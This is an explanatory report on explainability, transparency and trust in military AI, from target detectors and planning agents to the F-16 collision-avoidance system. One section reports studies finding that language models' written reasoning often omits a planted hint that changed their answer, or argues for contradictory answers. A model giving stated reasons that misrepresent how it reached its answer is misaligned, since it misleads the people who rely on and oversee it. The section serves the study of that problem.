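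An uncertainty estimate indicates how far to rely on a label, but does not give the reasons for it. It can be produced by training several networks separately and comparing their scores. If five networks score a vehicle at 0.81 to 0.86, the scores agree. If the scores run from 0.15 to 0.90, the picture is probably unlike those used in training, and the analyst should look for other evidence. The method fails when all five networks make the same error. For example, networks trained on the same winter pictures might all rely on tracks, and would then mislabel a tractor with similarly high scores.

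Uncertainty estimates are the quickest of these methods for a commander to use, while developers usually learn more from examples and heat maps. None of the methods makes the network itself interpretable.

### Faithful explanations and readable models

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. An explanation can look sensible to a user without being faithful, so researchers have to test faithfulness separately. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in image networks with random ones, which destroyed what the networks had learned. An explanation map that reflected this learning should then have changed greatly. Grad-CAM passed the test, but some other popular methods produced maps that hardly changed and mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

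Another check removes the evidence that an explanation calls important. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used one for software that detects cyberattacks on drones. They ranked the measurements behind each verdict by importance, replaced the top *k* with values drawn from the training data, and calculated how far the probability of the original verdict fell:

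Δₖ = *p*(original record) − average *p*(record with the top *k* measurements replaced)

If changing one measurement lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, the change Δ₁ is 0.5, and that measurement mattered. If the probability stays at 0.9, the explanation is probably wrong about the cause, unless another measurement carries the same information.

In a 2019 paper, Rudin opposes using such repairs for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black-box model, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Even if a surrogate agrees with a network 90 per cent of the time, its user does not know in which cases they differ. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read directly instead.

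She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities. In one of her examples, a model with a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted and whose workings are secret. The drone data give her some support. When Nguyen and colleagues compared six types of model, a single decision tree classified 77.5 per cent of records correctly and a neural network 74.5 per cent. The best model, which combines many trees, reached 81.1 per cent. The single tree would therefore misclassify about 36 more records in every 1,000 than the best model, and it would be readable only if it were small.

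Her argument applies well to systems like Lavender, whose data reportedly consist of facts such as contacts and changes of phone. A readable version of such a system could list the points that each fact added to a person's score. A reviewer who knew that a phone was second-hand could then subtract any points it had added. This would let people dispute the facts, though it would not make them good evidence of membership.

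This approach is hard to apply to images because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a short rule about pixels that finds tanks. Rudin and her colleagues have instead built networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a vehicle a tank because one part looks like a certain turret and another like a certain set of wheels. On pictures of birds, their network was nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. But it still uses learned numbers to judge whether two parts look alike, and critics have shown that this judgement can depend on things people would not notice, such as image compression. For the drone video behind most battlefield detections, the practical choice is therefore between an opaque model and a partly readable one.

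### Persuasion and delay

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so even a faithful explanation can do harm. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues later found that explanations could reduce overreliance, because people checked the AI more when the explanation made checking much easier than doing the task themselves. This fits DARPA's finding that the task has to be hard enough for explanations to help. An explanation that points to a turret under a net can turn a long search into a quick look, but a list of 40 weighted measurements may take longer to check than the original picture.

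Writing on The Forge, an Australian defence site, Nicholas Carroll suggests that a system should name the movements, radio emissions and recent locations that led it to call a vehicle hostile, so that commanders can compare them with what they know. This would help a commander who knows that a friendly unit used the same road that morning. But a commander who knows nothing else about the vehicle can only judge whether the reasons sound plausible, which they can even when the label is wrong.

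Explanations also take time to read. If analysts spent an extra 20 seconds reading one for each of the 1,094 alerts in the launcher example, they would need about six more hours. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute in total. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that wartime commanders will rarely be able to check complex explanations, and that a system may produce a reassuring explanation unrelated to its calculations. They cite a 2024 simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning an AI's logic, although this delay was harmful only if the AI's advice was good.

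Hill and Blair propose that armies rely on agreement between AIs instead of explanation. Several independently developed AIs could analyse the same problem, much as artillery crews compare independently calculated firing data before they shoot. A recommendation would reach the commander only if the AIs agreed, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This could be fast, but AIs that learned from similar data and receive the same reports may make the same errors, like the overlapping sensors in the launcher example.

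As with Patriot and Aegis, crews would do better to study explanations before an engagement. In DARPA's autonomy problem, the explanation likewise came in a review between missions.

### A dashboard, a chatbot and 57 participants

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the way software presents an explanation matters. Their study concerns drone operators, but the 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, and the paper does not report that any of them flew drones. They reviewed alerts about possible cyberattacks on a drone after the event, a task with less time pressure than a targeting decision.

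The researchers divided them evenly into three groups. One saw only the software's verdicts. Another had a dashboard with charts of the measurements behind each verdict, and could change a value to see how that affected the verdict. The third could question a chatbot, built on the language model Llama 3.1, that used the same evidence and answered in prose. Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts. The researchers had chosen them so that the software was right on 14 and wrong on six, and so that its stated confidence did not indicate which verdicts were right.

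Participants answered before and after they used the interface, so the study yields both measures of appropriate reliance from the aircraft experiments.

| Average per participant | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to its answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
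| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations raised accuracy, but they also made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer, especially in the chatbot group. Anyone who followed the software every time would have scored 70 per cent. The chatbot's users scored barely higher than that, and the dashboard's users scored four percentage points higher.

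A rough calculation suggests that the improvement came from reduced algorithm aversion. If each final answer simply accepted or rejected the software's verdict, the averages imply that people without explanations rejected about 3.4 of the 14 correct verdicts and 1.8 of the six wrong ones. People with the dashboard rejected about 1.0 and 1.8 respectively, and those with the chatbot 1.0 and 1.2. On these estimates, dashboard users caught no more errors than people without explanations, and chatbot users caught fewer. DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong would lead an army to hope for the opposite.

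These figures should be read with caution, partly because an unchanged number of errors caught is hard to reconcile with a halving of the score for keeping correct answers. That score is based on very few cases, since nobody had more than six wrong verdicts to resist, and each group had only 19 people. The significance tests found a difference among the three groups but did not separately compare the chatbot with the dashboard, so the gap between those two may be partly due to chance.

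Users rated their trust in the dashboard and the chatbot almost the same (4.20 and 4.23), so a survey of trust alone would have missed the difference in reliance. The chatbot's users also rated its explanations slightly more useful (4.10 against 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent prose made the advice easier to accept and its uncertainty harder to notice. They suggest making users check a claim against the charts before they can confirm a verdict, but they have not tested this. The check would add time to every alert, so an army might require it only when the software's confidence is low.

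### When a language model gives its reasons

The chatbot in that study described another model's calculations. Language models also generate reasons for their own conclusions, and armies have begun using these models to write summaries and, reportedly, to draft legal justifications. A reader may assume that the stated reasons describe how the model reached its answer.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this assumption in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning gave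 other grounds for the answer.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found the fault without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was greater than another, then reversed the question. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

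METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that when a model could not use a complicated hint without working through it in writing, its written reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint. Written steps are therefore better evidence when the model needed them to reach the answer. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Intelligence summaries are open to the simpler kind of influence. Suppose a model concludes that an enemy brigade will attack, and cites the arrival of fuel lorries and an increase in radio traffic. Both facts may be true, but the model may have reached its conclusion because the request mentioned that the commander expected an attack, or because an alarming report came first in the file. The model can follow such a cue without written working, so the summary may not mention it. In the first case, the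 commander would mistake his own expectation for independent confirmation.

An analyst can check each cited fact by opening the original report, if the summary links to it. This shows whether the facts are true, but not whether the model's conclusion depended on them. To test that, the analyst can run the model again without the commander's remark, with the reports in a different order, or without the fuel lorries and the radio traffic. If the model still predicts an attack without any of the evidence it cited, the prediction did not depend on its stated reasons.

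## Machines that recommend plans: laboratory and Air Force trials

Armed forces also want software that can recommend a river crossing or judge whether an enemy brigade means to attack next week. An analyst who doubts that a vehicle is a tank can look at the picture, but nobody can look up whether the crossing will succeed or what the brigade intends. The US Army and Air Force have both tested how people work with such software.

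### What a staff can check in advance

Anthony Pfaff, a philosopher and retired colonel at the US Army War College, watched the 18th Airborne Corps experiment with AI targeting over four years. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), he gives the example of software that flags an unusual pattern of armoured vehicles in a valley, spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suggest that it may be a feint or may protect something valuable, such as air defences. They can confirm the vehicles' positions with another sensor, but they can't observe the reason for the pattern, so they have to look for indirect signs of it, such as radio signals or the movement of supply lorries.

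A recommended plan is even harder to check than an estimate of the enemy's purpose. The enemy's purpose already exists, even if it is hidden, but a plan has no result until somebody carries it out, and that result depends on how the enemy responds.

A plan's result is limited evidence of whether the software was right to recommend it. Pfaff points out that a plan that fails may still have been the best available, while software may recommend a successful plan for bad reasons. A plan with a 60 per cent chance of success is better than one with a 40 per cent chance, but it still fails two times in five, and nobody sees how the rejected plan would have done. Forecasts are also hard to judge because people act on them. If no attack comes after software predicts one and the defender sends reinforcements, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the reinforcements prevented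 the attack.

A long record would average out such luck. Suppose software gives each of its forecasts a 70 per cent chance of coming true. A staff would need the outcomes of roughly 50 forecasts to tell whether they come true 70 per cent of the time or only half the time. A tank detector can produce 50 checkable labels in minutes, but 50 forecasts about brigade attacks might take most of a war to collect, and the enemy, the front and the software would all change in the meantime.

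Experience may not help either. Pfaff borrows Hill and Blair's example of Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Grant went against the accepted principles of the time by leaving his supply lines behind, crossing the Mississippi and moving between two enemy forces, and he captured Vicksburg. Pfaff accepts that this may have been a gamble under political pressure rather than a brilliant insight. Neither Grant nor his subordinate William Sherman had any measure or earlier experience from which to estimate the plan's chances.

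A staff can still check much of a plan before acting on it. If software plans for a column to cover 60 kilometres in two hours at 20 kilometres an hour, an officer can catch the error by checking the arithmetic. An engineer can reject a route that takes 70-tonne tanks over a 60-tonne bridge. Some planning software is prone to such mistakes. According to Pfaff, Scale Donovan, a product of the American company Scale AI, lacks the functions to calculate movement over terrain, so it would guess. Once the staff has corrected these errors, it is left with the plan's judgement about the enemy, for example that he will leave the far bank lightly defended.

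### The Army's model of agent transparency

The US Army Research Laboratory has proposed a way to help people judge such recommendations. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) covers agents, which are software or robots that recommend or take actions in pursuit of a goal. It defines transparency as how well an interface helps the operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The paper's model has three levels, adapted from Endsley's levels of situational awareness.

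| Level | What the display shows | Invented example for a convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | Leave the main road and take the northern one |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | A drone reported a roadblock, and the lorries cannot cross fields |
| 3 | The predicted result, the chance of success and the uncertainty | Arrival 20 minutes late, 80 per cent chance of avoiding the enemy, no observation of the northern road today |

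Endsley's levels of situation awareness build on one another, but an operator may not need all three levels of transparency. If time is short, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough.

The model aims for calibrated trust, so Chen and colleagues expect an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable to trust it less.

They also consider the case in which an operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. This matters more for plans than for labels, because a commander who rejects a plan usually still has to act, while an analyst who rejects a label can leave the vehicle unidentified.

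The third level is weak when nobody can yet check the forecast. In the convoy example, the same software produces both the route and the 80 per cent forecast. If it has misjudged the northern road, both will be wrong, and the number will make the route look better supported than it is. The reasons given at the second level, like heat maps, are useful only if they accurately reflect what produced the recommendation.

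### Experiments with drones and convoys

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, studied people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For every mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative, which gave participants a comparison that a detector's single label does not provide. Each participant worked at three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare the same people across levels rather than different groups.

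*Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency* (2016) summarises the developers' user tests of an interface of this kind and of another for infantry working with a ground robot. It reports that people and agents together performed better as transparency increased, and that participants' trust became better calibrated.

Showing uncertainty had less obvious effects. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that it did not raise trust any further, and that transparency can bring benefits without increasing workload. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better when an interface showed uncertainty, even though it seemed less usable. An army that chose displays by asking users which they liked might therefore buy one that leads to worse performance.

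*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that more information can also do harm. Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed the experiment at the University of Central Florida. Each supervised a simulated convoy of a manned vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. When a map icon marked a possible danger on the planned route, such as dense fog or heavy traffic, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected. Headquarters sent messages saying whether the danger was real or had cleared. Participants also had to watch the vehicles' video for threats and answer questions about the situation.

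RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong, over three missions of about half an hour each. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of three displays.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 6) | Share of wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detour only | 3.25 | 2.75 | 54% |
| The detour and the reason for it | 1.14 | 4.86 | 19% |
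| The detour, the reason and the age of the information | 2.65 | 3.35 | 44% |

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds. Adding the age of the information, for example that a report was four hours old, undid most of that reduction. Both differences were statistically significant.

The researchers also scored all 18 decisions together, so that nobody could do well by rejecting every detour, and they report that the extra information reduced performance.

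The reason probably helped because participants could compare it with other information. If RoboLeader gave fog as its reason for a detour, but headquarters had just announced that the fog had cleared, the participant could reject the detour.

The age of the information did harm, perhaps because it is useful only to someone who knows how quickly the information goes out of date. A commander reading a map needs to know both. After four hours, a report of a traffic jam is probably worthless, but a report of a minefield is probably still good.

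Wright and colleagues attribute the decline partly to overload and partly to ambiguity. Overload seems the weaker explanation, because the addition was only a few words long and the simulation paused while participants decided. If ambiguity was the cause, designers should keep the age and add what it implies, such as "the jam has probably cleared".

Some participants may also have accepted the detour out of caution rather than complacency. The researchers had told them that it was at least as safe as the original route, so accepting it was sensible for anyone unsure whether a danger had passed. The researchers still scored this as an error if the danger was gone.

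In a second experiment, participants also received information about the detour. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the two roads themselves. Differences between individuals had more effect. Adding the age again seemed to reduce performance, and people decided faster.

Workload does not clearly explain these results. The 2014 model predicted that more information would mean more work, but later tests suggested that it need not. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) links increased effort with more complacent behaviour, so an operator can apparently work harder at a display and still accept more wrong advice.

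The convoy researchers could count mistakes because they had decided in advance which detours were right, and participants could work out the right detour from headquarters' messages. A commander considering next week's attack has no messages that reveal the right plan. The experiment is good evidence that reasons help people catch a plan that conflicts with known facts, but it did not test whether reasons help them choose between two plans that both fit the facts.

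### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force, together with Canada and the United Kingdom, tested AI for battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight. The Air Force called this series of experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In human-machine teaming, people and software share a task and adjust to each other's work. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), the experiments tested and refined AI's potential to improve decisions and efficiency and to help allied forces work together.

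The U.S. Air Force calls the series "a significant step forward", but it organised the trials itself. The trials were used to refine the software as well as test it, so good results would need confirmation on scenarios the developers had never seen. The software might have improved only on the problems they used to refine it.

A fair comparison of software and human planners should also measure speed from the request to an approved plan. Suppose a program writes 20 plans in a minute, while a staff takes an hour to write three. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each plan, checking all the program's plans takes three hours and 20 minutes, while the staff's plans are written and checked in an hour and a half. The program is faster overall only if the officer can safely ignore most of its plans.

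Quality is harder to score because there is no answer key. Judges can agree fairly easily on whether a plan is feasible, for instance whether the aircraft have enough fuel. Whether it is the best plan is a matter of opinion, and judges might mark down an unfamiliar one, as they might have done with Grant's. Several judges should score each plan independently, without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it. A tougher test would pit the plans against a live opponent in a wargame, repeated many times because a single win could be luck.

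### Whether a good record is enough

Some designers base their trust in software on what philosophers call computational reliabilism. That trust depends on whether developers have verified and validated the model, how robust it is in varied conditions, how often it has succeeded and failed, and how experts judge all of this. Pfaff accepts this approach for detectors, whose labels people can generally check, but considers it insufficient for software that recommends plans or estimates enemy intent. A system's past performance offers little assurance in a new situation, and an output can be true without being useful to the commander.

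New situations raise the problem of distribution shift again, but a planning system's record still has some value. A system that has done badly in 30 exercises deserves less trust than one that has done well in 30, even if the next battle resembles none of them.

The same objection applies to people. Armies choose commanders partly by their records, although no two campaigns are alike and generals cannot always explain their best decisions. But officers have some idea how human experience carries over from one campaign to the next, and much less basis for guessing in what conditions a previously successful model will fail.

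Pfaff also sees a problem with responsibility. Armies hold commanders responsible for what they should have known. If this rule covers software that nobody can fully understand, commanders may refuse to use it. But if the rule excuses them for whatever they could not have known, people can blame their own failures on the software's opacity.

Pfaff instead asks how well people, software and data together fit the environment they work in. He compares an army to a living organism. Human senses are often wrong and miss most of the electromagnetic spectrum, yet people have survived with them. An army likewise needs an understanding good enough to adapt faster than its enemy. He proposes 13 measures of fit.

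| Type of fit | Pfaff's measures | When a staff could score them |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; detection of anomalies and trends; representation of uncertainty; intelligibility | Largely in tests before use |
| Inference | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; value for guiding action | At the time of the decision, by judgement |
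| Output and adaptability | Output quality; responsiveness to feedback; capacity to reassess | After the event or over repeated decisions |

### Applying the measures

Pfaff reports no trial of these measures and acknowledges their limits. How useful an explanation is for guiding action depends on how much risk a particular commander will accept, and nobody can fully assess a decision before carrying it out.

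The measures of representation are the easiest to apply. For detecting anomalies, he suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the software finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector in the earlier launcher example, with a precision of 8.7 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent, would have an F1 score of only 0.16 out of 1. But a staff can calculate F1 only after someone has established which cases were real. Whether an odd formation was a real sign of a feint may again depend on what the enemy intended.

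A staff would also have to test displays on the people who will use them. A screen that shows the age of each report would probably score well for fidelity, since Pfaff wants information to be up to date and in context, but a similar addition in the convoy experiment led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

Pfaff proposes that staff score plausibility by listing rival explanations, weighting the evidence and judging how well each explanation accounts for it. The table applies this method to the vehicles in the valley, using invented evidence. An explanation scores 1 for each item of evidence it accounts for, 0 for each it ignores and −1 for each it contradicts.

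| Evidence | Feint | Protecting air defences | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, irregular spacing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy radio traffic | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| No radar emissions | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Lorries arriving in daylight | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **2** | **1** | **0** |
| **Total, spacing counted three times** | **2** | **3** | **2** |

With equal weights, the feint ranks first. If the staff gives the spacing triple weight, because the spacing made the formation unusual, the air defences rank first. The exercise lets another officer see and dispute the staff's assumptions, but it does not show which weights are right.

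An enemy can also supply the evidence. In 2022, Russia's expectation of a Ukrainian offensive at Kherson would have scored high for plausibility and coherence. The offensive did take place, but preparing for it helped leave Russia exposed near Kharkiv.

One of Pfaff's broader standards could do harm. He wants systems to achieve "cognitive resonance", Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz's term for how closely recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Software that recommended only what a commander already favored would score 1, while a program that proposed Grant's campaign to a conventional general would probably have scored near 0. Pfaff warns that judging output by its agreement with experience can reinforce people's biases. He also uses the term more loosely for output that people can understand and act on, which would be a safer standard.

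Output quality is hard to test because Pfaff wants the chosen action to contribute more to its goal than any alternative would have, and nobody observes the alternatives. A staff could simulate them, but the results would depend on what the programmers assumed about the enemy. Responsiveness to feedback is easier to test. During an exercise, umpires could plant a report that contradicts the software's current explanation and measure how long the software and the staff take to revise it.

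Scoring the measures also takes time, because Pfaff would have commanders and staffs rescore all of them in every cycle. With three rival explanations, the four measures of inference require 12 scores, and the other nine measures bring the total to 21. At two minutes each, that takes 42 minutes, which is reasonable for next week's plan but far too slow for a target that may move in ten minutes.

This effort would be worthwhile if explanations with high scores were right more often than those with low scores. An army could test this in exercises, because the opposing side can reveal its real plan afterwards. If high-scoring explanations were right 70 per cent of the time and low-scoring ones 40 per cent, a sample of about 85 explanations, split evenly between the two groups, would give the army a good chance of detecting the difference. But the result would itself be a record of past reliability,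 so the army would still have to judge whether it applied to the next enemy.

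## Trust gained through use: collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A record of past reliability is most useful when the next case resembles the earlier ones. Cases in which an F-16 is about to hit the ground resemble each other because gravity, the terrain and the aircraft's ability to climb hardly change from one flight to the next. Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls when a crash is imminent. Engineers wrote its rules, and it contains no learned model. Pilots disliked it at first but came to trust it, and researchers interviewed and surveyed them during that time.

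### The last moment to pull up

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some pilots black out in a hard turn, while others lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. Older systems sounded a warning, which does nothing for an unconscious pilot and may not help a disoriented one.

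Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and known performance to continuously calculate the path it would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with an onboard terrain map. When the path would only just clear the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system or switch it off.

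The right height at which to act depends on the dive. Suppose an aircraft flies at a constant speed *v* towards flat ground, at an angle *γ* below the horizontal. A pull-up at five times gravity then loses a height of

(*v*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(5 − cos *γ*) ÷ 4]

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second (about 390 knots). It assumes that the aircraft continues its dive for two seconds while it rolls upright and the pull builds up.

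| Dive angle | Height lost in the first two seconds | Height lost in the pull-up | Lowest height at which to act | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 200 m | 130 m | 330 m | 3.3 s |
| 60° | 350 m | 480 m | 830 m | 4.8 s |

A system that always acted at 830 metres would be just in time for the steep dive, but it would interrupt the shallow one five seconds too early. A pilot diving at a target would soon switch it off.

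Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers therefore measured the margin in time instead of height. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer find an automatic recovery annoying and the last moment when a recovery can still succeed. If the budget were a second and a half, the system would have to act within that time, despite any errors in its map and navigation.

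The designers ranked three principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because a system that pilots switched off would prevent no crashes. The designers accepted that the system would miss some crashes, and aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds that had happened before. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the same 98 per cent as the system's capability, which is a stronger claim than a design aim.

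### What raised and lowered pilots' trust

Work on the system began in 1983 or earlier. Pilots fiercely resisted it even though it might save their lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. Joseph Lyons, who studies trust at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially disliked a system that took full control of their aircraft.

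In the 2015 study, Lyons and colleagues surveyed and then interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. Once satisfied that it would not interfere with a mission, they accepted it much more readily. They had also seen it work reliably in flight tests, and its automatic pull-up was the maneuver they would have flown themselves.

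A display feature also helped pilots trust the system. Two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery, and meet when the system is about to act. The marks let the pilot predict what the system will do next, although they don't explain its calculation. A pilot who sees them on hundreds of flights can learn the system's limits without waiting for an emergency.

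Unlike most pilots, test pilots take part in development and can ask the engineers questions. Some of the researchers who studied them also worked at organisations that tested the system. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore interviewed F-16 pilots in ordinary Air Force service, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* reports on the first year. These pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but they kept some scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware instead of its logic. Pilots who make that distinction can keep trusting the system after a single part breaks, but they may also excuse a real design flaw.

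*Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019), a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, partly supports this account. It found a strong link between how useful pilots thought the system was and how they used it. Either could influence the other, because pilots who leave the system on have more chances to see it work.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. A pilot who believes that it will always intervene may fly lower and more aggressively, using the two arrows as a guide to how much room is left. Lyons and colleagues warn of this, and some of the pilots in the later interviews thought the display could change how people fly. Flight recordings from before and after installation could establish how often this happens, which interviews cannot do.

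Boeing's MCAS, an automatic system on the 737 MAX airliner, shows what can happen when pilots know too little about a system's design. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the flight manuals. When the sensor gave false readings, crews faced repeated nose-down commands and contradictory warnings that their training had not prepared them for, and 346 people died in two crashes. The rules of MCAS were simple enough to explain in a paragraph, so it was opaque to pilots because it was kept secret. Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers concludes that aircraft should not secretly override their pilots, in a paper summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*.

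### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

The latest public count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Tal Galor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, gave this count on 2 December 2026 when she announced that Israel would install the system. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the same figures. They may be out of date, because they also appear on a Lockheed Martin page that still describes an installation planned for June 2019 as a future event.

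Each save is fairly convincing because the system waits until almost the last moment to act. If it acted earlier, many of the pilots it was credited with saving might have recovered by themselves. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot blacked out in an F-16V without the system and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026). He woke when another pilot called him repeatedly on the radio, and landed safely.

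The count is weaker evidence of how often the system fails, since it leaves out any equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. Even 12 saves with no failures would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system works in more than about 78 per cent of such dives. Evidence for a higher figure has to come from flight tests and the physics. The system also depends on other equipment. After another Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor told NOWnews that people should not blame the loss on the lack of the system, because it would not have worked if the aircraft's mission computer had failed.

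### Four conditions for learning from experience

Pilots learned to trust Auto GCAS under favourable conditions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people get enough practice and feedback to learn its patterns. Battlefield target detection meets these conditions less well than collision avoidance does. Kahneman and Klein also found that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

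Auto GCAS has one task and one manoeuvre. A pilot who has seen it recover from one dive knows roughly what it will do in the next. A detector may have to recognise dozens of types of vehicle, from several angles, in any weather, so a unit that has seen it find tanks in a field knows little about how well it will find launchers in a town. The unit can narrow the task by using the detector for only a few types of vehicle in one district. The unit would then learn how it behaves faster, but would have to treat every other label as unproven.

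The outcome of a recovery is obvious within seconds, but it is often hard to tell whether a detector was right. If a missile destroys a vehicle behind enemy lines, the wreck may not reveal whether it was carrying shells or furniture, and nobody learns that the detector missed a launcher until the launcher fires. Pilots also don't have to supervise Auto GCAS as they fly. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) deals with a different case, autopilots for air combat, whose users must divide their attention between the automation and their other tasks. Analysts who use detectors have the same problem, and they can't learn from errors they are too busy to notice.

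The two differ most in stability. A terrain map can be wrong about a new radio mast, but mountains are not camouflaged. Snow, mud, a lost turret or a new camouflage net can change how a tank looks to a camera, and Maven's early models lost more than half their accuracy when they moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

Pilots also share accounts of each event. Head-up display video from an Arizona training flight shows an unconscious student's F-16 falling, then rolling upright as he wakes. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that another rescued pilot, from an allied country, later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system. Accounts like these let pilots learn from someone else's emergency. Armies could share similar accounts of their detectors, and Ukraine's Delta already stores images and the history of attacks on a target. But a collection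 of successful strikes would mislead people unless it also included wrong labels and missed vehicles. Secrecy may keep records of these errors within one unit or company.

### People as handlers

Some researchers think people can learn to trust a system through use even when it is opaque and less predictable than Auto GCAS. Nathan Wood had already compared such systems to animals in combat roles, and *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) develops the comparison into a proposal he calls "humans-as-handlers". A soldier would work with an AI system, from its training to its repair after a mission, as a handler works with a military dog.

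Wood's first premise is that trust does not require transparency, since people also trust colleagues whose thoughts they cannot see. His second is that familiarity can provide much of what people expect from explanations. Tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what it is, and he thinks handlers could develop a similar feel for an AI system. In a fast battle, they may have such a feeling when they have no time to read an explanation.

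Wood also argues that someone who works with an unpredictable system should be called a "handler" rather than a "user", because a user expects a tool to do what it always does. A dog handler expects that the dog may disobey and has to decide when it is safe to let it off the leash. The handler of a military system is responsible for deciding when to use it, and should refuse an order to do so if it would put civilians at too much risk. Wood thinks this makes it clear who answers for the outcome.

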